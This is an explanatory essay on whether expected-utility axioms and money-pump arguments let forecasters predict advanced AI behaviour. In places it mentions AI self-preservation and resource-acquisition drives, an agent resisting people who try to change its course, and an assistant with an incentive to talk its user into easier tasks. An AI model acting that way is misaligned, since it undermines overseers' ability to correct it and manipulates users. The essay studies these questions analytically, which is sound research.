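# How far weak rationality axioms let one predict the behaviour of AI agents

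## What the axioms say and what a forecast needs

Decision theory studies how the choices of an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, relate to its beliefs and desires. The field's best-known result is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences meet four consistency conditions, called axioms, then the agent chooses as if it had given every possible outcome a score, its utility, and always took the option with the highest average score. People have used this result to try to predict the behaviour of advanced AI since at least 2007, because the axioms seem easy to satisfy and the conclusion seems to reveal a lot about the agent. How much it reveals depends on which choices the axioms exclude and what the forecaster wants to know.

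### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An agent prefers A to B, in the sense useful for prediction, if it would choose A when offered both. Bales (2023) uses this definition in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* because the goal is to predict AI systems, which is a separate matter from attributing mental states to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers instead think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice.

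The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The ranking of these three outcomes doesn't show how far apart they are in the traveller's preferences, but choices between lotteries do. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If the traveller is indifferent between the two when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The end points are arbitrary, and with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok's utility is 4. A second traveller with the same ranking could be indifferent at a chance of 1/10, and for that person Bangkok is barely better than Amsterdam.

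This procedure assumes that the traveller values a ticket at the average utility of its prizes. The four axioms are the conditions on preferences that justify this assumption.

### The four axioms

The notation A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it prefers A or is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The options can themselves be lotteries. The versions of the axioms below follow Bales.

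The completeness axiom requires that, for any options A and B, an agent weakly prefers A to B (A ≽ B), B to A, or both. Someone comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty may violate it by having no view about which is better, which is different from finding them equally good. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, violations are harder to find, since an agent that must choose will choose something. One sign would be an agent that keeps whichever option it already has, even when offered a slightly better version of the other, whereas an indifferent agent would switch.

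Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates a violation with the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, a man wired to a machine whose dial runs from 0 (no shock) to 1,000 (agony). Each step up earns him $10,000 and increases the pain by too little to notice, so he prefers every setting to the one before it. But at 1,000, with $10 million, he would rather be back at 0. Cyclic preferences like these expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it with a sure loss.

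The continuity axiom requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. In other words, a gamble between A and C is better than a certain B if the chance of A is high enough, and worse if it is low enough. People violate this axiom if they would accept no risk of death, however small, for ten dollars. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry points out that the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Bales has a case closer to AI, in which a system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay the same fixed sum to remove a 10% chance of it as to remove a 0.01% chance.

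Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both options should leave the preference between them alone. The economist Maurice Allais found the famous counterexample in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version there are a hundred numbered tickets, of which one wins, and the prizes in dollars are these:

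| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| L4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and also prefer L3 to L4. Yet the two lotteries in each pair have the same last column. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 is identical to L4.

### The representation theorem

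Suppose a lottery L yields outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU is the expected value of u. Theorems of this form are called representation theorems. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, so u and a·u + b represent the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

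Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that the "if and only if" makes the axioms an exhaustive test, so an agent that passes cannot fail some further test of the same kind of rationality on the same data. The equivalence also means that "the agent satisfies the axioms" and "the agent maximises the expected value of some u" are the same claim, so moving from the first to the second gives a forecaster no more information about what the agent will do.

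The claim does rule out some choices once the list of outcomes is fixed, as the Allais choices show. The expected utility of L2 minus that of L1 is 0.34u(2,400) − 0.33u(2,500) − 0.01u(0). The expected utility of L4 minus that of L3 is the same expression. We can therefore predict that an expected utility maximiser that prefers L2 to L1 will also prefer L4 to L3, without knowing how much it likes money.

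In most everyday choices, knowing how someone ranks the outcomes is not enough to predict what they will choose. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry works through the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry without an umbrella to carry has utility 10, being dry with one has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the person takes it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the person leaves it at home.

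The two versions differ in the utility of the middle outcome, staying dry with an umbrella. If m is this utility on a scale where getting wet is 0 and staying dry without an umbrella is 1, then taking the umbrella is worth m and leaving it is worth 0.4, because the chance of rain is 60%. In the first version m is 0.5, so the agent takes the umbrella, and in the second it is 1/3, so the agent leaves it. The theorem guarantees that some m describes an agent who obeys the axioms, but it doesn't determine the value of m. A forecaster who knows the agent's ranking of the outcomes, the chance of rain and that the agent obeys the axioms perfectly therefore still can't tell whether the agent will take the umbrella.

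The probabilities are given in these examples, but usually they aren't. For those cases, later theorems, of which Leonard Savage's from 1954 is the best known, derive both the agent's degrees of belief and its utilities from its preferences. The forecaster then has to estimate both.

### What "as if" means

The theorem doesn't describe the mechanism that produces the choices. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates this with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants to save as many lives as possible. Robert accepts every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and rejects every option that costs more than 600,000, and he never encounters an option in between. His choices fit a price of 510,000 dollars per life and a price of 590,000 equally well. He may have no figure in mind, perhaps because he finds it taboo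 to price a life, and may just rearrange the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else.

Philosophers including Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make the same distinction in general terms, objecting that fitting a description in terms of probabilities and utilities is different from having them. An agent that fits the standard description also fits others, in which its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it follows some rule other than maximising expected utility.

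Bales sets aside the question of whether a system calculates expected utilities or only behaves as if it did, on the ground that the difference doesn't matter for predicting the system. That is right if the "as if" claim covers every choice the system will face. But a forecaster normally has evidence for the claim over only a limited range of choices, and the mechanism may matter a good deal for what the system does outside that range.

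### Weaker and stronger sets of axioms

One set of axioms is weaker than another if every agent that satisfies the second set also satisfies the first, and some agents satisfy only the first. Weakening the axioms makes it easier to believe that an AI system obeys them, but it also allows more kinds of behaviour, so we can predict less from them.

Completeness and transitivity alone are a weak set of axioms. For a finite list of options, they are equivalent to the existence of an ordinal utility function, in which only the order of the numbers matters. An agent bound only by these two axioms can rank lotteries in any order, including the one in Allais's paradox. Other weak sets keep independence but drop continuity. An agent bound by one of these sets may put one kind of outcome absolutely first and use everything else only to break ties. Some mathematical models also drop completeness. Bales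 considers basing predictions about AI on such models, but worries that they may constrain behaviour too little to be informative.

How much a forecaster loses depends on which axiom they drop. Continuity is a claim about probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, and Andrews notes that conditions of this type have no content for a finite collection of options. Dropping it therefore removes no prediction that a finite test could have checked. Dropping independence removes the prediction about L3 and L4. Without completeness, the theory makes no prediction for some pairs of options.

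### What a useful forecast requires

A forecast has to exclude some possible behaviour. Yudkowsky's example of circular preferences is an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. With three toppings and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of choice between pairs, and transitivity excludes only the two circular ones. A forecaster who has seen the agent choose onion over pineapple and pineapple over mushroom can use transitivity to predict that it will choose onion over mushroom. But if the forecaster has only seen it choose onion over each of the other two, transitivity doesn't help predict its choice between pineapple and mushroom.

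A forecast must also cover situations that nobody has yet observed. Suppose Robert now meets an option that costs 550,000 dollars per life. He turns it down if his price is 510,000 and takes it if his price is 590,000, and both prices fit everything he has done so far. Andrews makes the same observation about choices from budgets, where many utility functions can fit one finite set of data.

The forecast should also be about decisions that matter. Bales distinguishes showing that an argument rules out some behaviour from showing that we learn anything important from it. We might learn that an AI system will never choose cyclically among pizza toppings, but people who worry about advanced AI want to know whether it will gather resources or resist being switched off.

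Discussions of AI and rationality often run three questions together:

- Do AI systems obey the axioms? This is a question of fact about particular systems, and researchers can test it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on the four axioms above and found that models which reason before answering comply more often than models which don't.
- What does obedience rule out? This is a question for mathematics, and the answer depends on the set of axioms and on how finely one describes the outcomes.
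- If a model obeys the axioms in one set of choices, can a forecaster use those choices to predict it in another? Perfect obedience in a questionnaire would leave this open. A model could answer a hundred questions about lotteries in line with one utility function and then act on a different one, or on none, when it is running code on somebody's server.

Forecasters hoped that weak axioms would be enough to predict much of an advanced AI's behaviour because nobody could yet examine such a system. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether the behaviour of AI systems would still be predictable after many generations of self-improvement. Drawing on von Neumann's economics, he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on the architecture of a rational economic agent, with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition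 and creativity. Omohundro (2008) expected drives like these in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic objecting, "You haven't seen an AI, so what do you think you know". An argument from axioms seemed to answer this objection because it required no knowledge of the machine's design, training or makers.

Bales concludes that the argument yields informative predictions only if the forecaster already knows something about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have, which is the sort of knowledge the argument seemed to make unnecessary. The argument also needs the premise that sufficiently capable systems obey the axioms.

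## Whether advanced AI can be expected to obey the axioms

The case for expecting advanced AI to obey the axioms is that an agent that breaks them loses money, or something else it values, and a capable system won't keep accepting such losses. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on that paper, he argued that this is because others can exploit an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility, so that it loses resources and gets nothing in return by its own values. Competitors already push firms towards consistency, and natural selection does the same to animals, but only on weaknesses that others are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would search its own design for every possible weakness and remove those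 it could fix without using too many resources.

Bales breaks the argument into separate claims. One is that a series of trades can lead any agent that violates an axiom to a sure loss. Another is that advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way. If both are true, advanced AI satisfies all four axioms, and the representation theorem implies that its preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility.

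The theorem doesn't support either claim. It connects the axioms with a utility function and involves no trades or losses. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's claim as a forecast, mistakenly says the theorem proves that agents who don't maximise expected utility are exploitable. Showing that requires separate arguments for each axiom, and some of these are much better than others.

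### Pumping money out of an agent

Transitivity has the best-known argument. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an essay on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky describes an agent that would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in San Jose than San Francisco, and in Berkeley than San Jose. It will pay $50 for a taxi each time. Suppose it starts in Berkeley with $1,000:

| Ride | Where the agent ends up | Money left |
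|---|---|---|
| None yet | Berkeley | $1,000 |
| Berkeley to San Francisco | San Francisco | $950 |
| San Francisco to San Jose | San Jose | $900 |
| San Jose to Berkeley | Berkeley | $850 |

The agent is back where it began with $150 less, and it is willing to make the same trip again. It would have been better off staying at home. The same happens with a fare of any size, since an agent that pays e at each step loses 3e per lap. But the agent has to value money, and it has to prefer each next city strongly enough to pay the fare.

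The money pump also requires the agent to judge each offer without considering later ones. If the agent knows that the driver will offer these three rides in order and leave for good at the first refusal, it can reason backwards. In San Jose it would accept the ride to Berkeley, so going to San Jose means ending up in Berkeley with $850. It prefers San Francisco with $950, so it pays $50 for the first ride, which it wanted, and refuses the second. Philosophers have designed other pumps to exploit agents that plan ahead, but these need further assumptions about how such agents choose.

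The money pump against violations of independence uses a version of Allais's lotteries. Yudkowsky's agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. It holds a ticket with a switch that starts at A. The ticket has a 10% chance of paying $1 million if the switch is at A, and a 9% chance of paying $5 million if it is at B. The agent pays a penny to move the switch to B.

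Someone now rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on any number but 9, the ticket pays nothing in either position, and the agent is one cent poorer than if it had never touched the switch. If it lands on 9, A becomes a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back. It then holds the same ticket as if it had never touched the switch, but is two cents poorer.

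Here too, an agent can violate independence without losing money if it plans suitably. If it foresees its change of mind, it can leave the switch at A and keep both pennies. Or it can move the switch to B, decide in advance to leave it there whatever the die shows, and pay one penny for the gamble it wanted. Decision theorists call this second policy resolute choice.

### Continuity and the one-penny premium

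Nobody has built a pump against violations of continuity, according to Bales. The closest thing is an argument that Bales calls quasi-exploitation. Take an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C that will never risk C to get A instead of B, however small the risk. Suppose that A minus one penny, written A⁻, is still better than B for this agent. Then

A⁻ ≻ B ≻ pA + (1 − p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

By transitivity, the agent will swap the gamble on the right for A⁻. In effect, it pays the same penny to get rid of any risk of C, however small.

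The agent escapes a risk of C each time it pays a penny, so it suffers no sure loss, though the payments may look extravagant. It isn't clear that an adversary could profit from the preference. If a swindler asked for £100 in return for a small chance of infinite good, the agent would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more for the same cause elsewhere.

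An observer would also find a violation of continuity hard to detect. An expected utility maximiser that values every dollar equally will pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of C if avoiding C is worth more than $10 million to it. The payment is therefore consistent with both a large finite stake and an infinite one. Bales doubts that advanced AI must avoid quasi-exploitation, and takes seriously the option of assuming continuity for simplicity. That assumption seems harmless for most forecasts.

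### The completeness axiom

More depends on the completeness axiom than on the other three. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given the most extensive set of money-pump arguments for the axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that he argues for completeness first and then uses it to argue for the others. If his argument for completeness fails, his arguments for the others lose a premise.

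His pump works on an agent with a gap in its preferences. For example, an AI system that manages a charity's grants might hold a literacy grant with $100 left over (A) when someone offers to exchange it for a health grant (B). The system has no preference between them, but it isn't indifferent either, because adding or removing $100 wouldn't make it prefer one. It may accept the exchange. The same person then offers a literacy grant with nothing left over (A⁻) for the health grant. The system again has no preference, so it may accept. It now holds A⁻ when it could have kept A, so it has lost $100 for nothing. An indifferent agent would have refused the second trade, because it would value B as highly as A and therefore more than A⁻.

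The system may accept both trades, but its preferences don't require it to accept either. The philosopher Elliott Thornley bases his reply on this. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report it, an agent can escape the pump by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the system refuses A⁻ and keeps the health grant. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it has none between A⁻ and B.

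Under Thornley's rule, a forecaster can no longer tell what an agent may do from its available options alone. An agent offered a plain choice between B and A⁻ may take either, but one that has just given up A will keep B. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that a choice should depend only on what still lies ahead, which Thornley's rule violates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule casts doubt on the principle. The rule also requires memory, so a system that starts each conversation with no record of the last one couldn't apply it across conversations.

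*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves formal versions of the reply. The motive was practical. Thornley had proposed using gaps in an AI's preferences to make it willing to shut down, and John Wentworth and David Lorell had objected that the gaps would lead the AI to choose options worse than others available to it. Petersen distinguishes forcing pumps, in which the agent's preferences require every step towards a loss, from non-forcing pumps, in which its preferences permit the loss but also permit avoiding it. An agent is *unexploitable* if it is immune to forcing pumps, and *opportunistic* if it is immune to both kinds.

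Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers at each decision the plans that are acceptable to it now, and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. The agent's preferences needn't be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. If the agent knows which decisions are coming, it never ends up with something worse than it could have had. This guarantee also holds under uncertainty if the agent reasons backwards from the last decision. If it instead makes a fresh plan at each step, the guarantee holds only if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

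The rule might close the gaps over time, because every refusal rules out some later choices. After enough refusals, the agent might behave just like one that satisfies the completeness axiom. Petersen proves limits on this for agents that face decisions they hadn't foreseen, assuming that chance plays no part. Some gaps can close, but only if new outcomes appear. Even then, if the agent can compare outcomes only within separate groups, its choice among the best members of the different groups stays open.

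For decisions that the agent does foresee, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument about a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. The mule arbitrarily sets off towards the hay. After a few steps we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred the hay all along. In a reply beneath Petersen's post, a reader objects that this distinction is of little use for safety, because once the agent has picked a plan, it will act as though its preferences had no gaps and may resist people who try to change its course. The distinction does matter for prediction, because we can't predict from the mule's preferences which way it will go before it sets off.

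Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for the completeness axiom succeeds if the aim is to model an AI's behaviour rather than describe how it decides, but doesn't develop the case. The idea has some merit, because an agent that reliably follows Thornley's rule does have a settled disposition in some situations where its preferences alone wouldn't determine its choice. But the forecaster has to include what the agent has turned down in the description of the situation, which makes the resulting model very different from a utility function over grants.

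Some developers may want AI agents to have incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI assistant that earns reward in whatever context its user sets. If it adds up its reward across contexts, it has an incentive to talk the user into giving it easier tasks. They propose preferences that are complete within each sequence of contexts but not across sequences, so that the assistant has no reason to steer the user. They say it is unclear how to build such an assistant at scale. If someone does, the known money pumps give it no compelling reason to complete its preferences.

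### Whether capable systems would remove the weaknesses

Yudkowsky argues that a capable system would remove a weakness that a money pump could exploit. An agent that has spent $150 on circular taxi rides can notice the waste without having heard of transitivity, and so can its programmers. A training process that rewards success would also tend to remove the habit. Arbital's essay doesn't predict perfect consistency, because that would take too much computation. For example, a mathematician might give a theorem a low probability and then, on hearing of a helpful lemma, give a higher probability to the theorem and the lemma both being true. These judgements are inconsistent, because no outside evidence has arrived and two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. Yudkowsky predicts that people won't be able to foresee any large inconsistency in an advanced agent, because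 any that was simple enough for us to foresee would also take the agent little computation to find and remove.

Yudkowsky allows for exceptions. Some inconsistencies may never harm the agent, so removing them wouldn't be worth even a little computing power. Developers might also make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware, while preventing it from improving itself.

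Bales thinks the exceptions are likely to be common, because immunity to exploitation is worth less than it seems. It doesn't benefit an agent that nobody would exploit anyway. To money-pump an AI with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, an adversary would have to know about the preferences, want to exploit them and have some of the mineral. Most of the ways people take advantage of each other also work on victims who satisfy every axiom. For example, fraudsters supply false information, employers use economic power and investors profit from knowing the market better.

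Making preferences consistent enough for this immunity also takes effort that an agent could put into something else, such as understanding the stock market. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more precise result from Camara (2022). For a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that both maximise the function and satisfy the axioms. The agent can either maximise the function approximately, or obey the axioms and give up on doing well by its original utility function.

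Repairing cyclic preferences has a less obvious drawback when an AI builds its own successor. Suppose the AI's preferences run A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and it repairs the cycle by giving the successor a preference for A over C. The successor will now pay to get A instead of C. Since the AI prefers C to A, the successor will be paying for an outcome the AI considers worse.

Bales finds some evidence in human institutions. Companies face strong pressure to decide well, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose that three board members rank three projects like this:

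| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one, and Z to X by two to one. Every member's ranking is transitive, but the board's preferences form a cycle. Firms still make decisions by board vote, presumably because real exploiters are rare or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk. The analogy to AI is loose, as Bales admits, because a board can't rewrite itself as an AI might. But it shows that a clear violation of transitivity can persist for a very long time under strong competition.

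Bales concludes with the weaker prediction that optimisation will push advanced AI towards behaviour that resembles expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations the system is likely to meet and especially where exploitation is a serious danger. The argument gives less reason to expect consistency in rare or novel situations.

### The pressure that remains

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a probabilistic version of the argument. The losses from violating the axioms make some behaviour more likely, but they do not guarantee that an AI will satisfy the axioms. Such losses give both the agent and its makers a reason to reform its preferences, and they put the agent at a disadvantage against more consistent competitors.

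Grace's example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 bought. Some utility function fits these purchases, as some function fits any behaviour. But if the assistant is driven internally by a liking for gym access and a liking for money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money it wants to keep and has a reason to change.

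Forecasters can also use Grace's guess that reformed agents will mostly resemble their former selves, with less internal conflict. An agent that used to treat a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a value such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting some exact sequence of red and blue balls.

The strength of the pressure on an agent to become coherent is unknown. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary for the research group AI Impacts, Grace lists what must be true before an agent corrects its own preferences. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money is good because each trade was good.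 Grace allows that the pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of this pressure, although machines may change much faster.

Tak and colleagues found that language models comply with the axioms more often when they reason first. One would expect this if thinking helps a system notice inconsistencies, but it doesn't show that the models were avoiding losses.

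### Forecasting with one axiom fewer

If we can't count on all four axioms, what we can still predict depends on which one is missing. Without continuity, for example, a purchasing system may rank suppliers first by the probability of a data leak and consider cost only to break ties. We can then predict that it will choose a supplier with a 0.01% risk over one with a 0.02% risk, whatever the difference in price, but only if we know the system's priorities.

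Without the completeness axiom, an agent's preferences are represented by a set of utility functions rather than a single one. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. When the functions disagree, the axioms don't predict which option the agent will choose. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) proves a representation result of this kind for choice under uncertainty.

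Suppose that the purchasing system trades money against staff time. One of its functions values an hour at $20 and the other at $60:

u₁ = dollars saved + 20 × hours saved

u₂ = dollars saved + 60 × hours saved

It can buy software that costs $100 and saves ten hours, use a free courier that saves four hours, or claim a $200 rebate that saves no time.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 | 500 |
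| Courier | 80 | 240 |
| Rebate | 200 | 200 |

Both functions rank the software above the courier, so we can predict that the system will choose it over the courier. They rank the software and the rebate differently, so if all three options are available, we can predict only that the system will choose the software or the rebate, not the courier. This is a set-valued forecast, which lists the choices the axioms still allow. Including the functions for every price between $20 and $60 wouldn't change the forecast, because any ranking that holds at both extreme prices also holds at all the prices between them.

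In this example, the software is worth $100 under one function and $500 under the other. We can predict that the system will buy the software if the rebate is below $100 and claim the rebate if it is above $500. We can't predict its choice if the rebate is between those amounts.

We would at first make the same forecast for a system that obeys all the axioms but has a single unknown price between $20 and $60. The forecasts differ once we observe a choice. If this system claims the $200 rebate, it can't value an hour at more than $30, and we can predict that it will claim any larger rebate. If the system with two functions claims the $200 rebate today, it may still turn down $250 tomorrow and buy the software. Without the completeness axiom, we learn less from each choice we observe.

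In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, and use only aggregate choices to bound how these utilities are distributed across a population. They also show how some data can reject the hypothesis that everyone in the population satisfies the completeness axiom. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

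If the system follows Thornley's rule, its past choices can also help us predict what it will do. Suppose it has just turned down the $200 rebate in favour of the software, and someone now offers it a $150 rebate in exchange for the software. The two functions rank these options differently, so we couldn't predict the choice from them alone. But $150 is worse than the $200 the system has already refused, so we can predict that it will keep the software.

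## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising utility

An advanced AI that obeys all four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, but the axioms don't restrict what that function is about. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that we can't predict anything from this alone, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. One of his examples was a robot that only twitches.

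### A utility function for a twitching robot

Let h be everything that has happened up to some moment, and let π(h) be the movement that the robot makes after h. Now give a utility to each complete history H of the world, from beginning to end:

U(H) = 1 if the robot makes the movement π(h) at every point in H, and U(H) = 0 otherwise.

If the robot behaves as it actually does, U is 1 whatever happens in the rest of the world, so its expected utility is 1. A plan that has a probability q of including any other movement has an expected utility of 1 − q. The robot's actual behaviour therefore maximises expected U. Ranking lotteries over histories by their expected U also satisfies all four axioms, as any ranking by expected utility does.

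The proof assumes only that the robot does a particular thing in each situation, so it also applies to a thermostat or a person. If the robot moves at random, we can use a function that gives every history the same utility. As Grace notes, a twitching creature might be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case none of its movements would be mistakes.

A forecaster can't use U, because writing it down requires knowing π(h), which is what the forecaster wants to predict. If the robot has so far twitched left, right and right, two functions of this type can both fit that record perfectly while one gives utility 1 to a left twitch next and the other gives it to a right twitch.

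Bales makes the same point with an agent that appears to be the victim of a money pump. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. But perhaps it wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. Suppose that getting each of these at the right time is worth two pennies to it, and that any other fruit is worth nothing:

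| What the agent does | Value of the fruit | Pennies paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the apple | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stops at the banana | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops at the carrot | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes all three trades | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Making all three trades is the best plan. There is no cycle, because an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 are now different outcomes. Redescribing outcomes like this can be reasonable. In Grace's example, someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to come home hasn't been foolish, since they may have wanted to spend time in Paris.

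Allais's choices violate independence if the outcomes are sums of money, but we can redescribe these outcomes too. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility, except that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is so galling that its utility is −1,000. This can happen only in L1. The expected utilities are then 2,399 for L1, 2,400 for L2, 825 for L3 and 816 for L4. An expected utility maximiser with this function prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as many people do.

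### The agent's beliefs

The forecaster also has to know what the agent believes. Suppose that carrying an umbrella lowers an agent's utility by 1, getting wet lowers it by L, and the agent thinks that rain has probability p. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −1 and leaving it has −pL, so the agent leaves it at home if pL < 1.

If we see the agent go out without an umbrella, every pair of p and L with pL below 1 explains its choice. It may hate getting wet but think rain very unlikely (L = 50, p = 0.01), or it may expect rain but hardly mind getting wet (L = 0.5, p = 0.9). If it then learns that rain is certain, it will take the umbrella in the first case and leave it at home in the second.

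Bales concludes that the model is informative only if we restrict the agent's beliefs as well as its utility function. We might assume, for example, that an advanced AI's probabilities will roughly match the evidence. The conclusion is a little too strong if we have fixed what each action leads to in each state of the world. No belief about the weather could then justify carrying an umbrella full of holes, because the agent is worse off with it whether or not it rains. But if the agent might also be wrong about the holes, we can explain the choice.

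### Possible and probable behaviour

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but objects that forecasts are about what is probable. Shah's construction shows only that the axioms don't rule out any behaviour, but they could still make some behaviours much more likely.

An agent can have conflicting preferences, and so a reason to change, even though some utility function fits everything it does. The assistant that overpaid for a gym membership is one example. Grace compares such an agent to a couple stuck in a parked car because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. From outside, they look like a couple who enjoy sitting there, but we expect them to drive off once they settle the argument. Grace doubts that many agents would end up like the twitching robot, because AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring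 about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks.

This is a good reason to think that some forecasts from utility theory have value despite Shah's argument. But Grace's forecast relies on what AI systems start out caring about, which depends on how people build them and doesn't follow from the axioms.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that every object perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But it argues that if it is a good idea for someone to model an agent as an expected utility maximiser, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that person. For example, a forecaster who assumes that a chess program maximises its chance of winning can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without a list of its moves. For the twitching robot,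 the utility function is no shorter than a list of its twitches. The axioms are therefore informative only if we restrict the utility functions we consider.

### Which differences between outcomes count

One restriction is on how finely we may divide outcomes. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks that turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, though his reasons make sense. If we count staying at home as two outcomes, the cycle becomes a ranking:

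home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

We can make any cyclic preferences transitive by dividing outcomes more finely. If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, we can count "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different outcomes, and put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who only wants a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about each pairing. If we may divide outcomes however we like, everyone's preferences are transitive, including Herb's.

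Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice could be such a difference. To apply this rule, we need to judge which individual preferences are rational, whereas the axioms concern only how preferences fit together. This can also be hard to judge. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It isn't obvious whether feeling silly should count as such a difference.

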